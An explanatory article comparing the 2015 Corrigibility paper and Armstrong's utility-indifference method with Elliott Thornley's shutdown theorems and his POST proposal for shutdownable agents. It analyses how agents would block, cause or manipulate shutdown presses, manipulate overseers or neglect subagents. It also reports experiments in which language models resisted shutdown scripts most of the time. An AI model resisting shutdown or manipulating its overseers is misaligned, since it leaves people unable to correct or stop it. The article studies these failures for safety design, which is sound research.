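# Elliott Thornley's shutdown theorems and POST proposal compared with the 2015 "Corrigibility" paper and utility indifference

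## The 2015 "Corrigibility" paper and Armstrong's utility indifference

The shutdown problem is to design an artificial agent that shuts down when its operators press a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, including Stuart Armstrong, posed it as a small test case for a wider property, corrigibility. A corrigible agent, as they define it, tolerates or assists correction. It lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, does not deceive them, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and builds new agents only if those are corrigible too. The paper proves six short theorems but does not solve the shutdown problem. The philosopher Elliott Thornley later generalized part of this work and proposed a different kind of agent.

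The agents in the 2015 paper maximize expected utility. A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. When the agent is unsure what an action will lead to, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. That sum is the action's expected utility. For example, an action with an equal chance of leading to an outcome with utility 10 or one with utility 0 has an expected utility of 5. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

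Such an agent resists shutdown without fearing death. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives the example of an agent that makes paperclips and resists shutdown because it expects to make fewer of them once it is off. A shutdown routine written into its code may not last, because an agent that can rewrite itself and foresee the routine's effect on paperclip production has a reason to delete it. The programmers therefore need to change the agent's goals so that it chooses to keep the routine.

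Soares and colleagues argue that penalizing the agent for deception or for blocking the button would not remove its incentive to keep the button unpressed. The agent would look for a method that the programmers' definition of "deception" does not cover. They compare the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil.

### Two goals in one utility function

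The model in "Corrigibility" has three steps. The agent takes a first action, a1, then makes an observation, which includes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then takes a second action, a2, which may be to shut down. The problem arises at the first step, when the agent can still affect whether the button is pressed. It could block the button, talk the programmers out of using it, or provoke them into using it.

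The programmers supply two utility functions. The normal one, U_N, is their first attempt at writing down what they want, and they do not fully trust it. The other, U_S, rewards shutting down. The task is to combine the two into a single function U for the agent to maximize throughout, and U has to meet five desiderata:

1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if the programmers press the button.
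2. U gives it no incentive to prevent the press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause a press.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes U_N.

The obvious combination uses U_N when nobody presses the button and U_S when somebody does. In the simplest version, U_S assigns one fixed utility to shutting down and a lower one to anything else. If the agent had only U_S, the size of these utilities wouldn't affect its choices, so 1 for shutdown and 0 otherwise would be equivalent to 1,001 and 1,000. But once the programmers have joined U_S to U_N, the agent compares utilities across the two branches, and their size matters a great deal.

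Theorems 1 and 2 make this precise. Consider an action that costs the agent something by the lights of U_N and lowers the probability of a press. By Theorem 1 there is a threshold such that, if the shutdown payoff lies below it, the agent prefers this action to its normal one. Theorem 2 is the mirror image: for a costly action that raises the probability of a press, there is a threshold above which the agent prefers that. (Not every action of this shape is sinister, as the authors note. An agent might take extra trouble to make a subagent corrigible, and its programmers might relax as a result.)

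The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Suppose the normal action is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and manipulating the programmers in either direction lowers that to 9. The probability of a press is 0.5 by default, 0.1 if the agent works to prevent it, and 0.9 if the agent works to cause it. The agent's expected utility then depends on the payoff for shutdown as follows.

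| First action | Shutdown pays 5 | Shutdown pays 9 | Shutdown pays 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal action | 7.5 | 9.5 | 11.0 |
| Prevent the press | 8.6 | 9.0 | 9.3 |
| Cause the press | 5.4 | 9.0 | 11.7 |

With a payoff of 5, the agent prevents the press; with 12, it causes one; and with 9, it leaves the button alone. The agent does better by preventing the press when the payoff is below 7.75 and by causing one when it is above 10.25, so only payoffs between those limits are safe. The safe range extends further below 10 than above it because the agent incurs the penalty for manipulation only if nobody presses the button, which is likely when it prevents the press and unlikely when it causes one.

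The safe range exists only because manipulation reduces the agent's utility. If the loss is 0.1 instead of 1, the range runs from 9.775 to 10.025. As the loss approaches zero, the range narrows to the single value 10, the amount available to the agent when the button isn't pressed. Soares and colleagues note in a footnote that, in general, the smaller this loss is, the closer the payoff must be to exact balance. This is a problem because a very capable agent could presumably manipulate people with little loss.

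The argument also applies outside the shutdown case. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* derives the same results from casino gambles, where a player who wants money will give up a little of one prize for a better chance at the larger one. The shutdown case is distinctive in how much harm can follow from assigning too much utility to shutdown. An agent that wants its button pressed but cannot reach it has a reason to do something harmful enough that the programmers will press it.

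### Armstrong's correction

In the toy example, the programmers could just set the payoff to 10. In practice, they do not know in advance how much utility the agent will be able to get, and that amount changes over time, so the payoff would have to change with the agent's expectations. An agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery has a lot to lose from being shut down. If its prospects collapse instead, it begins to find shutdown attractive.

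Armstrong had already worked out a way to do that in *Utility indifference* (2010). He imagines a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A very intelligent AI would plan to take control of the detonator or the guard too. But if it did not care whether the explosives went off, seizing them would add a step that could go wrong and gain it nothing. To get this effect by hand, someone would have to set the utility of being blown up equal to the utility of defecting, and nobody knows the AI's utility for defecting.

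The construction avoids the need to know. Take an event X with two outcomes, 1 and 0, such as a quantum measurement, and arrange for X to set off the explosives with very high probability. Then sort the possible worlds into groups, where all the worlds in a group share the same history up to X. Within a group E, write U(E1) for the expected utility of the worlds where X comes out 1, and U(E0) for that of the worlds where it comes out 0. The worlds with outcome 0 keep their old utility u. Each world ω with outcome 1 gets a new one:

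v(ω) = u(ω) − U(E1) + U(E0)

In the average over worlds with outcome 1, the first two terms cancel, leaving U(E0). Both outcomes now have the same expected utility whatever the agent has done, so its decisions before X do not depend on how probable each outcome is. The programmers need access to u but don't need to understand it. Armstrong preferred a quantum event to an ordinary coin toss because its probability stays fixed and because the agent can never become certain that one outcome is impossible, in which case the correction would require dividing zero by zero. The report also warns that a self-improving agent might keep the correction but still undermine its purpose, for example by raising the utility of defection in worlds where X never takes place.

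Armstrong gave an everyday example of the idea in a blog post, *Proper value learning through indifference*. A donor gives £10 a day to a malaria charity and values a gift to Oxfam a tenth as much. The donor would neither gain nor lose by switching to Oxfam if the malaria charity received £9 in compensation, since the £10 Oxfam gift still counts for £1. The correction to a utility function likewise adds the value of what the agent gives up and subtracts the value of what it gets instead.

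Soares and colleagues used a variant without the separate random event. They applied the correction to the button press itself. If nobody presses the button, U equals U_N. If somebody does, U equals U_S plus a correcting term that depends on the agent's first action:

f(a1) = E(U_N | no press; a1) − E(U_S | press; a1)

E(U_N | no press; a1) is the agent's expected utility under U_N if it takes action a1 and no press follows. The other expression is its expected utility under U_S if it takes a1 and a press follows. The first term of f is a bonus that removes the incentive to prevent a press, and the second is a penalty that removes the incentive to cause one.

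Theorem 3 shows that an agent that observes a press chooses its second action to maximize U_S. The term f depends only on the first action, which is already fixed by then, so f is a constant and cannot affect the choice. This satisfies Desideratum 1.

Theorem 4 concerns the first action. If no press comes, the agent expects E(U_N | no press; a1). If a press comes, it expects its utility from U_S, plus the bonus, minus that same utility from U_S, which again leaves E(U_N | no press; a1). The two branches are equal for every first action, so the probability of a press does not affect the agent's choice, and the agent will not sacrifice any U_N, however little, to change that probability. In the numerical example, the normal action now scores 10 and both kinds of manipulation score 9, whatever number the programmers chose for U_S.

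Theorem 5 states the same fact in terms of behavior. Before the observation, the agent acts exactly like a U_N-maximizer that believes the button won't be pressed, and it continues to act like one if the button isn't pressed. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* illustrates this with a casino attendant who asks a player to divide $100 between a red box and a blue box. A coin toss will decide which box the player gets, but the attendant will adjust the amount in the blue box to match the red one. A sensible player therefore puts all $100 in the red box and ignores the coin toss.

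### What the corrected agent does wrong

The problem is that the player has also stopped thinking about the blue box. Suppose the agent is starting a construction project and has to write software for the heavy machinery. It can include a feature that brings the machinery to a safe halt when somebody presses the button, or leave the feature out and save a little time. U_S heavily penalizes a shutdown in which the machinery keeps running. But by Theorem 6, the agent leaves the feature out if doing so gains anything by U_N, however small the gain and however large the loss by U_S.

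Suppose, again as an illustration, that the safe software is worth 9.99 by U_N and the careless software 10, and that a press then yields 0 by U_S with the safe software and −1,000 with the careless. With the safe software, the correcting term is 9.99 − 0 = 9.99, so a press is worth 9.99 in total. With the careless software, the term is 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010, so a press is worth 10 in total. The correction cancels the entire loss of 1,000 and leaves the careless software ahead by 0.01. Arbital's lesson is "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function", and it credits the argument to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein.

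The same goes for new subagents, extra hardware and the agent's own source code. The agent gives up the ability to shut down whenever keeping it would lower U_N at all, so desideratum 4 fails completely. Any agent that behaves exactly like a U_N-maximizer until somebody presses the button must take the extra hundredth, so the fault is not a slip in the formula. Soares and colleagues conclude that desiderata 4 and 5 are in tension, and that it is unclear how much time and effort an agent ought to spend on staying interruptible. They add that "at all costs" is no answer either, since an agent might then waste resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down.

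A different failure comes from the words "no press" in the correcting term. Suppose the agent observes the result of a fair coin toss along with the state of the button, and U_N is 10 for heads and 0 for tails. The agent can watch the coin, or it can first build a mechanical arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

By Theorem 4, the agent ranks these options by their expected U_N given that the button is not pressed. If it just watches, the absence of a press carries no information about the coin, so the expectation is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expectation is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though this leaves the coin's odds unchanged and means the agent will shut itself down half the time.

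This is consistent with the claim that the agent will not sacrifice anything to change the probability of a press. The arm gives it a correlation between bad news and button presses. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news", a phrase the philosopher David Lewis had used to criticize evidential decision theory, the view that you should choose the act you would most like to learn you had chosen. The same pattern can arise without a coin or 50-50 odds. An agent could bet everything on a very unlikely outcome and arrange for the button to be pressed if that outcome does not occur.

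Conversely, if an arm already exists that presses the button on heads, the agent has an incentive to remove it. More alarmingly, an agent that expects its programmers to shut it down after something U_N counts as very good news has an incentive to change the programmers. An agent that cannot reach its own button may commit itself to destructive behavior whenever things go badly, so that somebody will press the button. Desiderata 2 and 3 therefore both fail, though Theorem 4 had seemed to secure them.

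"Corrigibility" suggests that some form of counterfactual reasoning, in which the agent asks what its action would cause rather than what it would be evidence for, might stop the agent from managing the news. It presents the neglect of shutdown ability as seemingly harder to fix, because the compensating utility that causes it is central to how indifference works.

### Armstrong's own version and later work

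Soares and colleagues write that Armstrong's own version of indifference keeps agents from neglecting their ability to shut down, but still leads them to act as if they had incorrect beliefs, and so to take bad gambles. Armstrong presented that version at the same workshop, in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015). In it, the button sends a signal down a wire, where a random event almost always lets the signal through but can block it. The correction sets the value of a signal that gets through equal to the value of one that does not, so the agent behaves as if no signal could ever get through.

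Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, observe that an agent that treats an event as impossible will bet against it at any odds. Here the signal is all but certain to work, so the agent would readily stake everything on it failing and would almost surely lose. Armstrong and O'Rourke nonetheless list "effective disbelief" among the goals of indifference methods, as something a designer might want.

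The point about shutdown ability is harder to accept. Armstrong says that the AI has no motive to protect the button and may dismantle it for raw materials, and he mentions subagents that lack the value-updating component as an open issue. The formula also counts against the point, because the new utility function still appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the loss of 1,000 in the construction example would cancel as before.

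The wire does seem to avert the coin-toss failure. If the agent builds the arm and the coin lands tails, the correction gives it what it would have had if the signal had failed after tails, which is 0. Building the arm is then worth 5, the same as watching, provided the agent cannot tamper with the random event. Armstrong also accepts that the agent will give up anything it may value in the future for a tiny gain now, and calls this "a feature of the setup, not a bug".

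Later researchers kept working on utility maximizers. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, adds a safety layer that counteracts the agent's incentive to resist changes to its goals, and proves results about the layer in a model of agents that can reason about preserving their utility function. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, classify this as an indifference method and evaluate indifference methods in general against a formal standard they call shutdown instructability. To meet it, an agent must obey every shutdown request, ensure that its overseer requests shutdown whenever shutdown would be better than continuing, and never make itself so indispensable that turning it off does harm.

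Indifference achieves only a weaker form of this standard, in which the agent obeys the requests it receives, and only under strong assumptions. One is that an agent planning as if no request will come still leaves its overseer able to judge when to make one. Carey and Everitt give an example where this assumption fails. An overseer prefers shutdown half the time and, if left alone, requests it exactly then. The indifferent agent manipulates the overseer because doing so serves its normal objective, then obeys every request it receives. The overseer therefore never makes some of the requests it should have made, and its expected utility is −1/4, no better than if the agent had shut down.

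Jessica Taylor's repair, causal indifference, makes the agent plan both for a world with a shutdown request and for one without, while ignoring its influence over which one occurs. Unlike utility indifference, this gives the agent a reason to keep its subagents obedient, but the agent still manipulates the overseer in the example. Carey and Everitt found that none of the earlier proposals they examined was fully shutdown instructable.

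In 2015, Soares and colleagues already doubted that any simple combination of U_N and U_S would work. Even with a perfect way to combine them, someone would still have to write U_S, and it is not obvious what shutting down means for an agent that is halfway through constructing a building. Letting go of the controls immediately might endanger people nearby, while dismantling the building could keep parts of the agent running for days. They wrote that further solutions may involve "abandoning the utility maximization framework entirely", although they did not yet know what could replace it.

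## What Thornley's three theorems add to the 2015 results

The 2015 theorems apply to agents that maximize expected utility, so they leave open whether another kind of agent would behave better around its shutdown button. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Thornley asks how few assumptions about an agent are enough to show that it would interfere with the button. The paper proves three theorems, none of which requires the agent to maximize expected utility.

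### Indifference and preferential gaps

The theorems are about trajectories and lotteries. A trajectory is one possible sequence of the agent's states and actions from start to shutdown. A lottery is a probability distribution over trajectories, with probabilities that reflect the agent's own beliefs. Each action gives the agent a lottery, so it ranks its actions by ranking the lotteries. Words like "believes" and "prefers" here mean only that the agent acts as if it had beliefs and preferences.

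An agent weakly prefers X to Y if it ranks X at least as high as Y. If it also weakly prefers Y to X, it is indifferent between them. If it weakly prefers neither to the other, it has a preferential gap. An agent's preferences are complete if it has no preferential gaps between lotteries.

An agent that is indifferent between two options, or has a gap between them, strictly prefers neither, but only a gap can survive a small improvement to one of the options. Someone who is indifferent between two £10 notes will take whichever comes with an extra penny. Someone torn between a job as a teacher and a job as a translator may still be torn after the school adds £50 to the salary. Expected utility maximizers never have gaps, because they compare options by assigning each one a number. If the numbers are equal, they are indifferent, and otherwise they prefer the option with the higher number.

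### The First Theorem: from preference to action

In what Thornley calls a shutdown-influencing state, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. If somebody presses the button, the agent shuts down at once. The agent's choice changes only the probability of a press. It doesn't change what is likely to happen given a press or given no press, so the agent gives up nothing by manipulating the button.

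By the First Theorem, an agent in such a state that prefers the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent the press, and an agent that prefers it pressed will reliably try to cause the press. The theorem has six conditions:

1. **Option Set Independence.** The agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on which other lotteries are available.
2. **Backward Induction.** The agent predicts what it would choose at the next step and uses that prediction to evaluate its present actions.
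3. **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.** If two trajectories differ only in whether the agent tried to manipulate the button, the agent is indifferent between them.
4. **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.** If the agent is indifferent between two prospects, moving probability from one to the other leaves it indifferent.
5. **Transitivity.** If the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z.
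6. **Better Chances.** The agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower chance of X.

The proof first shows that only the probability of a press matters to the agent. Shutting down after trying to prevent a press differs from shutting down after leaving the button alone only in the attempt, and conditions 3 and 4 make the agent indifferent to the attempt. The same is true of staying on. If the agent prefers staying on, Better Chances then implies that it prefers whichever action makes staying on most likely. Thornley also assumes that an agent never takes an action if it prefers another available one, so this agent always prevents the press.

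Even a very slight preference for staying on is enough to make the agent manipulate the shutdown button, since doing so has no downside for the agent. The proof is useful even if the conclusion seems obvious, because it shows exactly which assumptions the conclusion rests on, and completeness isn't one of them.

### The Second Theorem: why a lack of preference is fragile

Under these conditions, an agent with no preference about whether the button is pressed has no reason to change the probability of a press. The Second Theorem shows how hard it is for a useful agent to avoid having such a preference.

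Suppose the agent satisfies Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness, and lacks a preference between X and Y. Then it prefers any improved version of X to Y, and it prefers Y to any worsened version of X. The same holds with X and Y swapped. This follows because Completeness rules out preferential gaps, so the agent must be indifferent between X and Y. If it prefers X+ to X, Transitivity then implies that it prefers X+ to Y.

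Thornley applies this to an agent whose job is to discover facts. Its life can be short or long, and in either case it can discover 0 to 5 facts. Between lives of the same length, it prefers the one with more facts. An agent without preferences like these would not be very useful.

Six short lives and six long ones make 36 short-long pairs. If the agent lacks a preference between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 2, it must prefer that short life to a long life with 0 or 1 facts, and prefer a long life with 3, 4 or 5 facts to that short life. Each short life can therefore be in at most one pair where the agent lacks a preference, so there are at most 6 such pairs, and the agent has a preference in at least 30.

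The exact count depends on the tidy rankings in the example. A real agent could be useful even if it only generally preferred more facts, but it would still have many preferences between lives of different lengths. By the First Theorem, those preferences give it reason to manipulate the button whenever it can do so without giving anything up.

In the 2015 model, if the agent could manipulate the shutdown button without losing utility, only one payoff for shutdown was safe. The Second Theorem reaches the same need for an exact balance without using utilities or probabilities. It also shows why choosing the payoff more carefully would not be enough. If a designer makes the agent indifferent between one short life and one long life, the agent will have a preference between that short life and each of the other five long ones.

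### The Third Theorem: what a patient agent will pay

Manipulation usually takes time, energy and computing power that the agent could have used to pursue its goals, and losing these might be enough to deter it. The Third Theorem concerns how much an agent is willing to give up to manipulate.

This time Thornley uses numbers, with the utility at each step measuring how far the agent achieves its goals at that step. Write ⟨i, j⟩ for a trajectory with utility i early and j later, and ⟨i, shutdown⟩ for one in which a press comes before the agent can get the later utility. (The full theorem allows further steps before, between and after these.) The agent is patient about a particular trade if both of these hold:

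- It prefers ⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ to ⟨i, j⟩, so it gives up e now to gain ke later.
- It prefers ⟨i, j⟩ to ⟨i + e, j − le⟩, so it declines an extra e now that would cost it le later.

The more patient the agent, the smaller k and l can be.

The Third Theorem keeps the three conditions of the Second and adds that the agent cares only about its utility at each step and when the shutdown button is pressed. By Completeness, the agent prefers continuing to shutdown, prefers shutdown to continuing, or is indifferent between them. If it prefers ⟨i, j⟩ to ⟨i, shutdown⟩, Transitivity makes it prefer ⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ to ⟨i, shutdown⟩, so it accepts an early loss to stay on. If it prefers shutdown, it also prefers ⟨i, shutdown⟩ to ⟨i + e, j − le⟩, so it turns down an early gain to shut down. If it is indifferent, both results follow.

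Suppose the fact-discovering agent gets one unit of utility from each fact and would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, which doesn't take much patience. Suppose also that it doesn't care whether it shuts down immediately or after one more step in which it finds nothing. It then prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩, so it would forgo 50 facts at the first step to avoid shutdown at the second and find 101 facts instead. A perfectly patient agent would forgo as many as 100.

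The theorem establishes preferences between trajectories. Thornley says only that these preferences "suggest" a willingness to spend resources on manipulation. That caution is warranted, because in the proof the agent gets a larger later gain, as well as continued operation, in return for its early sacrifice. An agent that only slightly prefers to continue operating might not give up e just to receive the original j.

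Costly manipulation was already part of the 2015 results. In the proof of Theorem 1, Soares and colleagues show that the agent pays to prevent a press when

δ(v − c) > pχ

Here χ is the utility the agent loses by manipulating, p is the probability that nobody presses the button if the agent doesn't manipulate, and δ is how much manipulation raises that probability. The agent gets v if it manipulates and nobody presses the button, and c if it shuts down. With the numbers from the earlier example, the inequality becomes 0.4 × (9 − c) > 0.5 × 1, which holds when c is below the threshold of 7.75.

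In that model, the payoffs and probabilities determine whether a sacrifice deters the agent. The Third Theorem connects an agent's patience with the size of the sacrifice it will make. Designers have reason to want patience, because an agent with none would pursue only what it could get at the next step, and Thornley expects such an agent to look to us as if it were "flailing wildly".

### How far the generalization goes

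Thornley claims three advances over the 2015 theorems. He says his theorems apply to a wider class of agents, specify when an incentive to manipulate the shutdown button leads an agent to act, and reveal trade-offs between being shutdownable and being useful.

The First Theorem best supports the claim about a wider class, because it covers agents with preferential gaps and agents that no utility function could represent. The Second and Third Theorems assume Completeness, but they still cover agents that rank every lottery, but not by expected utility.

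The claim about action also holds up. Theorem 1 of the 2015 paper compares one manipulative action with one default action, so it leaves open whether the agent would prefer some third action to both. The First Theorem covers all the options in its setting and establishes what the agent will do. But that setting is more restrictive, because the agent gives up nothing by manipulating.

The trade-offs are also new. An agent that makes finer distinctions between outcomes will more often have a preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed, and a more patient agent will sacrifice more to act on that preference.

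Thornley's three theorems leave out several parts of the 2015 work. They have no counterpart to the 2015 paper's Theorem 6, which concerns an agent that gives up its ability to shut down for the smallest gain. Thornley mentions that an agent might create versions of itself that ignore the button, but his theorems don't cover new subagents. They also don't cover the rest of corrigibility, such as repairing a broken button or accepting modification. Thornley calls his narrower aim "shutdownability", meaning that the agent shuts down when we want it to.

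The model also assumes that the agent shuts down once somebody presses the button, which Soares and colleagues had to ensure with U_S. It leaves out the mechanical arm that presses the button after tails. The arm changes what an unpressed button indicates about the coin, whereas an action in a shutdown-influencing state may change only the probability of a press.

### Using the conditions to look for a way out

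Decision theorists usually study how agents actually choose or how rational agents would choose. Thornley proposes a third branch, constructive decision theory, which is the study of how we want artificial agents to choose and how to build agents that choose that way. His theorems are meant to help designers do this. To be sure that a useful agent won't manipulate its shutdown button, a designer has to be sure that the agent violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. For each condition, the designer can ask whether training a useful agent to violate it is feasible, and whether the violation would help keep the agent shutdownable.

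Giving up some of the theorems' conditions offers little hope of solving the shutdown problem. An agent that violated Backward Induction could not think even one step ahead, and one that violated Better Chances would hardly act sensibly under uncertainty. We may be able to train useful agents that violate Transitivity or condition 4, but it is hard to see how that would help keep them shutdownable.

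Making the agent impatient is more promising. Designers could reward it less for later achievements, though this would make it somewhat less useful. They would then have to make sure that manipulation always required the agent to give up more than it was willing to.

Another option is to give the agent an aversion to manipulating the button, so that it violates condition 3. But if trainers penalize an agent for blocking the button until it stops doing so, it may learn to avoid only that method and still be willing to build a decoy button or enlist another agent. Or the aversion may be general but too weak to hold when the agent has an unusually good opportunity. Thornley argued in 2024 that nobody understood AI systems well enough to rule out either possibility, and concluded that such an aversion could be at most part of the solution.

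Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is more hopeful that agents will violate this condition without special training. Thorstad criticizes the use of the First Theorem in arguments that AI threatens human survival. Those arguments depend on the claim that it is difficult to design a competent agent that shuts down on request when its actions would otherwise lead to existential catastrophe. But the theorem concerns what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to shut down, and the request can change what it prefers. For example, Thorstad's dog prefers eating something disgusting to dropping it until someone tells it to drop it.

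A shutdown request could change an agent's preferences in two ways. It is evidence that continuing to operate may be disastrous, so the agent may come to prefer shutdown. And an agent that respects human wishes will care whether it has defied a request, which violates condition 3.

How much a shutdown request persuades the agent depends on what it values. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that is uncertain about its utility function and aims to maximize people's internal satisfaction. It would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but they expect it would still resist a shutdown meant to stop it from drugging people. Thornley's version of the problem has a further difficulty, because if the request persuades the agent that shutdown is better, the First Theorem implies that it will try to get the shutdown button pressed. Thorstad deliberately allows this, but Thornley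 does not.

The two disagree about what training will teach agents about respecting human wishes. Thorstad argues that designers need to train a specific aversion only if their agents are otherwise disposed to cause catastrophes and ignore pleas to stop, and that this is a much stronger claim than saying agents will not always do what we want. The experiments Thorstad discusses give some support to each side. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues had thirteen models solve math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all since superseded, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. Instructing them to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In follow-up work at Google DeepMind, three leading models stopped resisting once the researchers explained how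 to comply. None of these tasks involved serious harm.

Thorstad is right that the First Theorem alone does not support a conclusion about catastrophe, because it doesn't establish which agents will satisfy its conditions. The objection is weaker against using the theorems in design, because a designer who relies on an agent's respect for requests is relying on the agent to violate condition 3, and still needs evidence that it will do so reliably. Thorstad also does not discuss the Second and Third Theorems, which connect the problem to usefulness.

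That leaves Option Set Independence and Completeness. Thornley classifies Armstrong's utility indifference as a violation of Option Set Independence, because the correcting term depends on what else the agent could do. Suppose the agent has one way to keep running, worth 1. The correction makes shutdown worth 1 too, so the agent is indifferent. If the agent gains a second way to keep running, worth 2, the correction raises the value of shutdown to 2, because the agent would choose the second way if left running. The agent now prefers shutdown to the first way of running, although neither of those options has changed.

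Indifference avoids the knife edge because the value of shutdown rises to match any improvement in the long trajectory. The violation appears only when we compare situations with different options. Within a single situation, the corrected agent is still an ordinary expected utility maximizer, as the 2015 proofs assume. Thornley sees some promise in this approach but points to the failures that Soares and colleagues found.

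No condition gets a clear yes to both of the designer's questions in the 2024 paper. Thornley chose to give up Completeness. His POST proposal is for agents that have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. If an agent's lack of preference between a short trajectory and a long one is a preferential gap, improving one of them need not make the agent prefer it.

Thorstad objects that training agents to be neutral about episode length would impose a high "safety tax", a loss of performance in exchange for safety. In one small grid world with two coins, an episode lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and has time to collect both coins. An agent trained to be neutral about length randomizes between short and long episodes, so it collects fewer coins on average. The loss grows without limit as the designer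 adds coins that the agent can reach only in a longer episode.

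## How incomplete preferences are meant to remove the need for exact balance

Agents in Thorstad's grid world are meant to choose randomly between short and long episodes. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to satisfy Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A POST-agent has many preferences between trajectories with the same number of timesteps before shutdown, and none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley used to call the idea the Incomplete Preferences Proposal.

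Thornley defines preference by behavior. An agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X when both are available, and lacks a preference if it would choose at random. To tell a preferential gap from indifference, we can improve one option slightly and see whether the agent still chooses at random, which an indifferent agent would not.

Utility indifference has to adjust the value of shutdown whenever the agent's prospects change. A POST-agent needs no such adjustment, because improving the long life doesn't make it prefer that life to the short one. Under POST, the fact-discovering agent lacks a preference in all 36 of its short-long pairs instead of at most 6, and it still prefers more facts to fewer within each length.

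POST requires much larger preferential gaps than people usually have. Someone torn between teaching and translating would probably choose teaching if the school doubled the salary, whereas no change, however large, gives a POST-agent a preference between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley sees no reason why a gap should have a maximum size. POST also puts almost no limit on what the agent prefers among trajectories of the same length, so he argues that it could keep even an agent that cares only about paperclips from resisting shutdown.

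*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) also uses incomplete preferences, but they belong to the human. Language model trainers often ask a person to pick the better of two answers. If the person finds the answers incomparable, forcing a choice may produce inconsistent picks. The person then looks irrational to the machine, which can weaken its reason to defer to them. For shutdown, the paper relies on a layered utility function in which obeying a shutdown instruction outranks any amount of success at the task, which also removes the need for exact balance. But the priority has to depend on whether the human wants shutdown, and Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to learn from preference data.

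### From trajectories to lotteries

An agent that chooses at random between a short life and a long one would also resist shutdown at random if resisting guaranteed the long life and allowing shutdown guaranteed the short one. Thornley argues that a capable agent in the real world never faces that choice, because it is uncertain what its actions will lead to. It might think that resisting gives a 99% chance of the long life and allowing shutdown gives a 1% chance, so both lengths are possible whichever it does.

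Thornley calls two lotteries same-length if they give positive probability to exactly the same trajectory-lengths, even if those probabilities differ. He argues that a competent agent's options will always be same-length lotteries, because otherwise the agent would have to give some length zero probability. If the agent updates in the standard way, no later evidence could raise that probability. The agent might also bet everything it had against that length for no gain. Armstrong and O'Rourke noticed the same fault in agents that treat a working shutdown signal as impossible.

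Preferences Only Between Same-Length Lotteries (POSL) extends POST from trajectories to lotteries by requiring that the agent have no preference between two lotteries unless they are same-length. Thornley derives POSL from POST and three further conditions that he expects competent agents to meet, and adds that the same training could instil it directly. The extension is natural because an agent with no preference between any short trajectory and any long one has little basis for preferring a lottery among short trajectories to a lottery among long ones.

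POSL permits preferences between resisting and allowing, but it doesn't determine them. For that, Thornley uses a condition called If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts. Suppose one lottery leads to X₁, X₂ and so on, and another leads to Y₁, Y₂ and so on, with every probability strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose also that:

- the agent lacks a preference between any two of the Xs;
- it weakly prefers each X to the Y with the same number;
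- it strictly prefers at least one X to its counterpart.

The agent then prefers the first lottery, whatever the probabilities are.

In Thornley's illustration, an ice cream shop gives away a flavor chosen by spinning a wheel, and you have no preference among the flavors. The server offers to bias the wheel for a dollar. You would refuse, because you would be paying only to make some flavors more likely than others. Thornley expects training to produce the same behavior in artificial agents. Nobody will mind if an agent that fetches coffee chooses at random between two identical cups, but its trainers will correct it if it spends its user's money bribing the barista to hand over the right-hand cup.

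To combine the two conditions, let X₁ be what the first lottery gives if the agent's life has the shortest possible length, X₂ what it gives at the next length, and so on. By POSL, the agent lacks a preference between any two of these, so the condition against costly shifts applies. The result is Neutrality: if one of two same-length lotteries is better at some length and at least as good at every other, the agent reliably chooses it. In other words, the agent never accepts a worse result at some length, with no better result at any other, to make one length more likely. Thornley also describes an unpublished derivation by Sami Petersen that replaces the condition against costly shifts with a dominance principle. It sorts trajectories into classes with no gap between them and compares lotteries class by class.

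### Why a neutral agent allows shutdown

Thornley's main example is an agent that cares only about paperclips and knows that people want to shut it down. If it resists, it loses one paperclip at the first step but is much more likely to reach a second step.

| Action | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
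| Resist | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown, because it expects 1.8 paperclips from resisting and 1.2 from allowing. A neutral agent compares the two actions separately for each length of time it might run. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip instead of 0 if it runs for one step, and 3 instead of 2 if it runs for two, so it allows shutdown.

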